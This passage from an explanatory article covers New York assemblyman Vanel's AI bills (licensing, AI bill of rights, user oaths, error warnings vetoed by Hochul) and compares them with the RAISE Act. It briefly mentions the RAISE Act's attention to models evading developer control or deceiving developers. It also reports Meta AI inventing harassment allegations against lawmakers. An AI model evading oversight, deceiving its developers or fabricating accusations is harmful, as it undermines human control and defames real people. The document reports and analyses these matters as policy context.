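The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8195* (2023) shows that the bill never left the Assembly's Science and Technology Committee. Vanel reintroduced it as A3356 on 27 January 2025, the same day as the current commission bill. The New York State Assembly's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act* (2025) adds three sponsors, Blumencranz, Hyndman and Levenberg. It renumbers the sections and replaces "his or her" with gender-neutral wording, but does not change the substance and keeps the reference to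 paragraph (f).

In August 2025, LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A03356* listed no Senate companion. In late June 2026, Legilist's *A 3356* still showed the bill in the Assembly committee, with no action since 7 January. The legislature had ended its session earlier that month after passing a fairly wide range of other AI bills, including two on children's use of chatbots, according to City & State (2026). Like the commission and lease bills, A3356 will lapse at the end of the legislative term unless it passes.

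### Comparison with the RAISE Act

While A3356 was in committee, New York enacted a different law on dangerous AI, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, with changes that brought it closer to California's AI safety law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares Vanel's bill with the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

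| | A3356 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone who develops or operates a high-risk system | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Harm in question | Significant harm to one person or more | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
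| Before operating | A license from the secretary of state | Large developers file a disclosure statement, which needs no approval |
| Managing risk | Ethics board, annual report to the state, source code review | Large developers publish a safety framework and must follow it |
| Changing a system | Approval for modifications, upgrades and rewrites | A public report on each new or substantially modified model |
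| Reporting incidents | No fixed deadline | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Penalties | Civil penalties, misdemeanors and felonies | Civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

The RAISE Act would not affect the firm in Buffalo, because its model is far too small. The companies behind the largest chatbots would probably fall under both measures, since government agencies use their products to help make decisions. So the RAISE Act does not make A3356 redundant. The RAISE Act deals with rare disasters involving a few very large models, while most of the harm A3356 addresses would come from ordinary systems that make mistakes or treat people badly.

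A3356 requires a way to shut a system down but does not address the possibility that the system might resist. The RAISE Act goes further on loss of control. It requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, including a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, and to report some cases of a model deceiving its developer.

Both houses passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025. Open States' *S 6953* records the Assembly's approval but not individual votes, so it does not show whether Vanel supported the act. The New York State Assembly's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) lists 41 sponsors, including Hyndman, who also sponsors Vanel's licensing bill, but not Vanel himself. Most Assembly members did not sponsor the act, so his absence from the list does not indicate that he opposed it.

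## Bills on automated decisions, user notices and personal responsibility

On 13 October 2023, two weeks before the licensing bill, Vanel introduced two shorter AI bills. A8129 would give New Yorkers rights when software makes or influences decisions about them. A8105 would make users of certain AI systems promise, under penalty of perjury, not to misuse them. In May 2024 he added A10103, which would require generative AI systems, those that produce text, images, sound or video on request, to warn users that their output may be wrong. Only the warning bill has had a successor pass both houses, and Governor Hochul vetoed that successor in November 2026.

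### The New York artificial intelligence bill of rights

Vanel reintroduced A8129 as A3265 on 27 January 2025. The New York State Assembly's *New York artificial intelligence bill of rights* (2025) matches the 2023 version in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2023) except for its section numbers.

The bill covers any "automated system" that could meaningfully affect New Yorkers' civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services, such as health care and government benefits. An automated system is any software or process that uses computation to make or aid decisions, collect data or otherwise interact with residents. An employer's spreadsheet that ranks job applicants would probably count. The bill's protections fall into five groups:

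- **Safety:** developers must test systems before release and monitor them afterwards, and nobody may keep using a system that fails the requirements.
- **Discrimination:** designers, developers and deployers must test for unjustified differences in how a system treats people of different ages, races, sexes and other protected groups, and residents can read the results.
- **Privacy:** systems may collect only the data they strictly need, and continuous surveillance is banned at work, at school and in housing where it would probably limit people's rights.
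- **Notice and explanation:** people must learn that a system is in use, who is responsible for it, and how and why it contributed to a result that affects them.
- **Human alternatives:** people can opt out in favor of a human "where appropriate", and can get a timely human review if the system makes an error or they want to appeal.

These groups follow the five principles of the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding white paper that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022. Their headings are nearly identical to the Blueprint's and in the same order, and the bill's statement of intent endorses the Blueprint by name. The bill also keeps the Blueprint's reference to "Rancherias", a term for certain Native American communities in California.

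The main difference is legal force. The Blueprint describes what systems "should" do, whereas most of Vanel's bill, unlike the licensing bill's ethical code, uses "shall". Vanel also added a penalty and some categories from New York's discrimination law, such as domestic violence victim status.

But changing the verb is not enough to turn advice into a workable law. One clause requires that any existing practice of "complex notice-and-choice" for broad data use "shall be transformed", without specifying who must transform it or by when. Several reports must be public "whenever possible", which gives companies wide discretion not to publish them.

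### An example: a rejected job applicant

Suppose a woman in Rochester applies for a warehouse job, and the employer's screening software rejects her because she spent two years out of work caring for a parent.

If software screened a woman's application and counted a gap in her employment against her, A3265 would give her a right to know both facts. She could read the system's impact assessment, which might show that the software rejected far more women than men for such gaps. That would suggest the gap was acting as a proxy for sex, which the bill requires designers, developers and deployers to guard against. She could also ask for a person to reconsider her application, although that person could reject her again for the same reason.

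If the employer ignored her, she could not sue under the bill, but the attorney general could seek a penalty of at least three times the damage caused. The money would go to the state. If she would otherwise have got the job and took three months to find a similar one, she would lose about $10,000, and the minimum penalty would be $30,000. If the employer had only failed to explain a justified rejection, the damage, and therefore the minimum penalty, might be zero. She could still use existing discrimination law, which the bill does not replace.

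The bill also leaves unclear whom the attorney general would sue. It gives residents rights against people "developing" automated systems but penalizes an "operator", a term it never defines. The warehouse could deny developing the software, and the developer could deny operating it. Other sections give duties to "deployers", so Vanel probably meant to cover employers, but a court would have to settle the question.

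The same rights would apply if a state agency's software had refused her a benefit. But the attorney general would then be suing one part of the state for money owed to the state as a whole, so the penalty would be a weak deterrent.

Neither version has had a floor vote. A8129 was still in the Assembly's Science and Technology Committee when its session ended. LegiList's *A 3265* dates the 2025 bill's latest committee action to 7 January 2026, and the New York State Assembly's *A03265 Summary* shows no Senate companion.

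### Oaths of responsible use

A8105 puts responsibility on the person using the AI. The operator of a covered system that New York residents can access would have to make every user open an account. Before opening it, the user would give a name and address and affirm a statement under penalty of perjury. In the New York State Senate text of the 2025 version, A1342, users affirm that they have not used the system in the listed ways, are not doing so, do not intend to and will not.

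According to BillTrack50, the listed uses are creating or spreading content that:

- causes injury;
- promotes illegal activities;
- is defamatory or harmful;
- intentionally spreads false information about people, groups or events of public interest.

The operator would have to send each oath to the attorney general within 30 days. An operator that failed to do so could be fined $3,000 or three times the profit it made from that user.

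Vanel amended the bill twelve days after introducing it. The first version, in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8105A* (2023), applied to "high-impact" systems, meaning those that could "cause disruption to the social fabric" if people used them improperly. The amended version calls them "generative or surveillance" systems and drops that condition. Both versions cover systems that can create or alter images, video, audio or written language so well that the result is indistinguishable from the source it imitates, so for these systems the amendment mostly changed the name. Today's ordinary chatbots would very likely be covered.

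The oath might make some people think before they post a fake video of a neighbor. It would also give investigators a signed statement and a name. But perjury is hard to apply to a promise about the future. A user who sincerely promises not to defame anyone, then defames someone a year later, did not lie when making the promise. To convict, a prosecutor would have to show that the user already intended to break the promise when making it, or had lied about past use. Someone planning a fraud could also give a false name.

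The attorney general would collect the names and addresses of many people who had done nothing wrong. A service with a million users would send a million oaths. The bill does not limit the account requirement to New York residents.

Senator Jeremy Cooney introduced a companion bill, S8206, in January 2024, but the Assembly bill never left the Consumer Affairs and Protection Committee. Vanel reintroduced the bill as A1342 on 9 January 2025. FastDemocracy's *A 1342* lists the new bill's last action as a referral to the same committee on 7 January 2026.

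### The warning bill and its successor

A10103 grew out of a chatbot's false accusations against Vanel and other legislators. In April 2024 a reader sent City & State a screenshot in which Meta AI, the chatbot in Facebook Messenger, had invented a sexual harassment case against a state lawmaker. Reporters then entered the names of more than a dozen lawmakers with the words "sexual harassment". City & State's *Meta AI falsely claims lawmakers were accused of sexual harassment* (2024) reports that the chatbot invented allegations, investigations and punishments for most of them. Those falsely accused included Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who chaired the Senate's technology committee.

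Vanel's office then checked eight common chatbots and found that only half consistently warned users about errors, according to City & State. He introduced A10103 on 3 May, and Gonzalez followed with S9450 on 15 May.

The first version, in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A10103B* (2024), required a warning that output "may be inaccurate". The second added "and/or inappropriate". The third broadened the definition of generative AI, which had covered only systems designed for consumers. The Senate passed Gonzalez's matching text, and the Assembly substituted it for Vanel's bill on 6 June. The session ended before the Assembly voted on it.

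Vanel reintroduced the bill as A3411 in January 2025 and amended it twice. The table compares the final 2024 text (LegiScan's *Bill Text*, 2024) with the two amended versions (the New York State Assembly's *Warnings on generative artificial intelligence systems*, 2025, and *Notices on generative artificial intelligence systems*, 2025).

| | S9450-A, 2024 | A3411-A, May 2025 | A3411-B, June 2025 |
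|---|---|---|---|
| Message about the output | May be inaccurate and/or inappropriate | May be inaccurate and/or inappropriate | May be inaccurate |
| How to display it | A conspicuous warning, designed to inform users consistently | A conspicuous warning, designed to inform users consistently | A clear and conspicuous notice |
| Maximum penalty | $25 per user or $100,000, whichever is less, for each year | $1,000 per user for each instance | $1,000 per user for each instance |

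All three versions put the duty on the system's "owner, licensee or operator", so both a shop that licenses a chatbot for its website and the company that made the chatbot would be responsible.

The wording became milder in 2025, but the maximum penalty rose sharply. Under the 2024 bill, a company that failed to warn a million users would have owed at most $100,000 a year. Under the final version, it could owe up to $1,000 for each instance, or $1 billion for one instance per user, and the bill does not define an instance. A court would be unlikely to impose anything close to the maximum, but a company's lawyers would have to take it into account.

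In 2024 Vanel told City & State that he expected regulations to specify how the warnings should look and how often they should appear. Neither the final 2024 text nor A3411-B requires any agency to write them.

The Assembly passed A3411-B on 28 January 2026. The Senate passed it on 9 March by 58 votes to 2, according to PRIA's *Requires notices on generative artificial intelligence systems*.

### Hochul's veto

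Hochul announced the veto on 20 November 2026. She wrote that she supported "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI", but that this bill took "an inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and would cover artistic content not meant to be factual. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other technology companies had lobbied against it. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association had also lobbied her on the bill.

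Hochul could have signed the warning bill in return for the sponsors' agreement to amend it the following year, as New York governors often do. According to *Full list* (Clark, 2026), she made such deals on at least five of the 61 bills she decided in the same batch, but the warning bill was among the 21 she vetoed. Vanel told Campbell that he thought the bill's language was already flexible enough for different platforms. He hoped to work out a compromise in 2027, provided that he and Hochul agreed that "some sort of disclosure is important".

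### Whether a notice would work

In August 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked Hochul to veto the bill because terms such as "inappropriate" and "consistently" were vague. Its letter, CCIA (2026), quotes an older text, and Vanel had removed both words from the notice requirement before the legislature passed it. The association's question about voice systems still applied, because the bill requires a notice on the "user interface" and does not explain what a voice assistant should do.

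CCIA also argued that people stop noticing warnings they see too often. It cited a 2019 study of cookie consent notices and a 2023 review of how nurses respond to equipment alarms. Both are relevant to repeated interruptions, but they are weak evidence about a notice that a company could display once, in a fixed place, such as a line of text under a chat box.

The American Fintech Council (2026), which represents financial technology companies and banks, made the same argument without citing a study. It also warned that users who did heed the notice might distrust correct information about their accounts or payments. Either could happen, but the council gave no figures for how often.

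Its better point was that users cannot tell from the words "may be inaccurate" which answers to check. A chatbot is more likely to be wrong about an obscure state legislator than about the capital of France, but the notice would be the same for both.

The Meta case also shows that a notice can do little. A Meta spokesperson said the company already told users, within its AI features, that answers might be inaccurate or inappropriate. Its chatbot still made up the accusations. A notice might lead a reader to doubt such a story, but it does not correct the story or compensate the person accused. Vanel's survey of eight chatbots measured whether they carried warnings, so it does not show whether users paid attention to them.

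### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to force people or companies to speak, as well as its power to silence them. CCIA argued that courts have allowed mandatory warnings only when the science is undisputed, as with cigarettes.

That standard is stricter than the one the US Supreme Court set for commercial advertising in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). The court allowed a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" if the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. The statement in A3411-B is hard to call controversial because ChatGPT already displays a similar one. Removing the word "inappropriate" also helped Vanel's case, because whether an answer is inappropriate is often a matter of opinion.

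Hochul's objection about art is harder to answer, since *Zauderer* dealt with advertising. Telling the user of an image generator that a painting of a dragon "may be inaccurate" serves no obvious purpose. But the burden would be smaller than her statement suggests, because A3411-B requires the notice only on the system's interface, so a studio that made a film with AI would not have to put it in the film.

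A narrower bill could cover general-purpose chatbots but exempt tools sold only for making art or entertainment. It could also cap the penalty and specify how voice systems should comply. Those changes would meet most of the objections and still cover the kind of product that generated the false accusations against Vanel.

### Political messages, facial recognition and a co-sponsored bill

Vanel's A3327 of 2025 would require disclosure when AI converses with people in political messages. New York's 2024 budget had already required a disclaimer on election material that uses AI, as City & State reported. Unlike a leaflet, a conversation can mislead a voter into believing that a campaign volunteer is listening and replying. This disclosure would also be more informative than the one in A3411-B, because most chatbot users know that they are using AI, while someone answering a text message from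 a campaign may not.

A8788, also from 2025, concerns a study of facial recognition. BillTrack50 lists Vanel as one of many sponsors of A8884, another AI bill in the same session, though he did not introduce it. The site gives the bill's last action as a transfer to the Science and Technology Committee on 12 January 2026.
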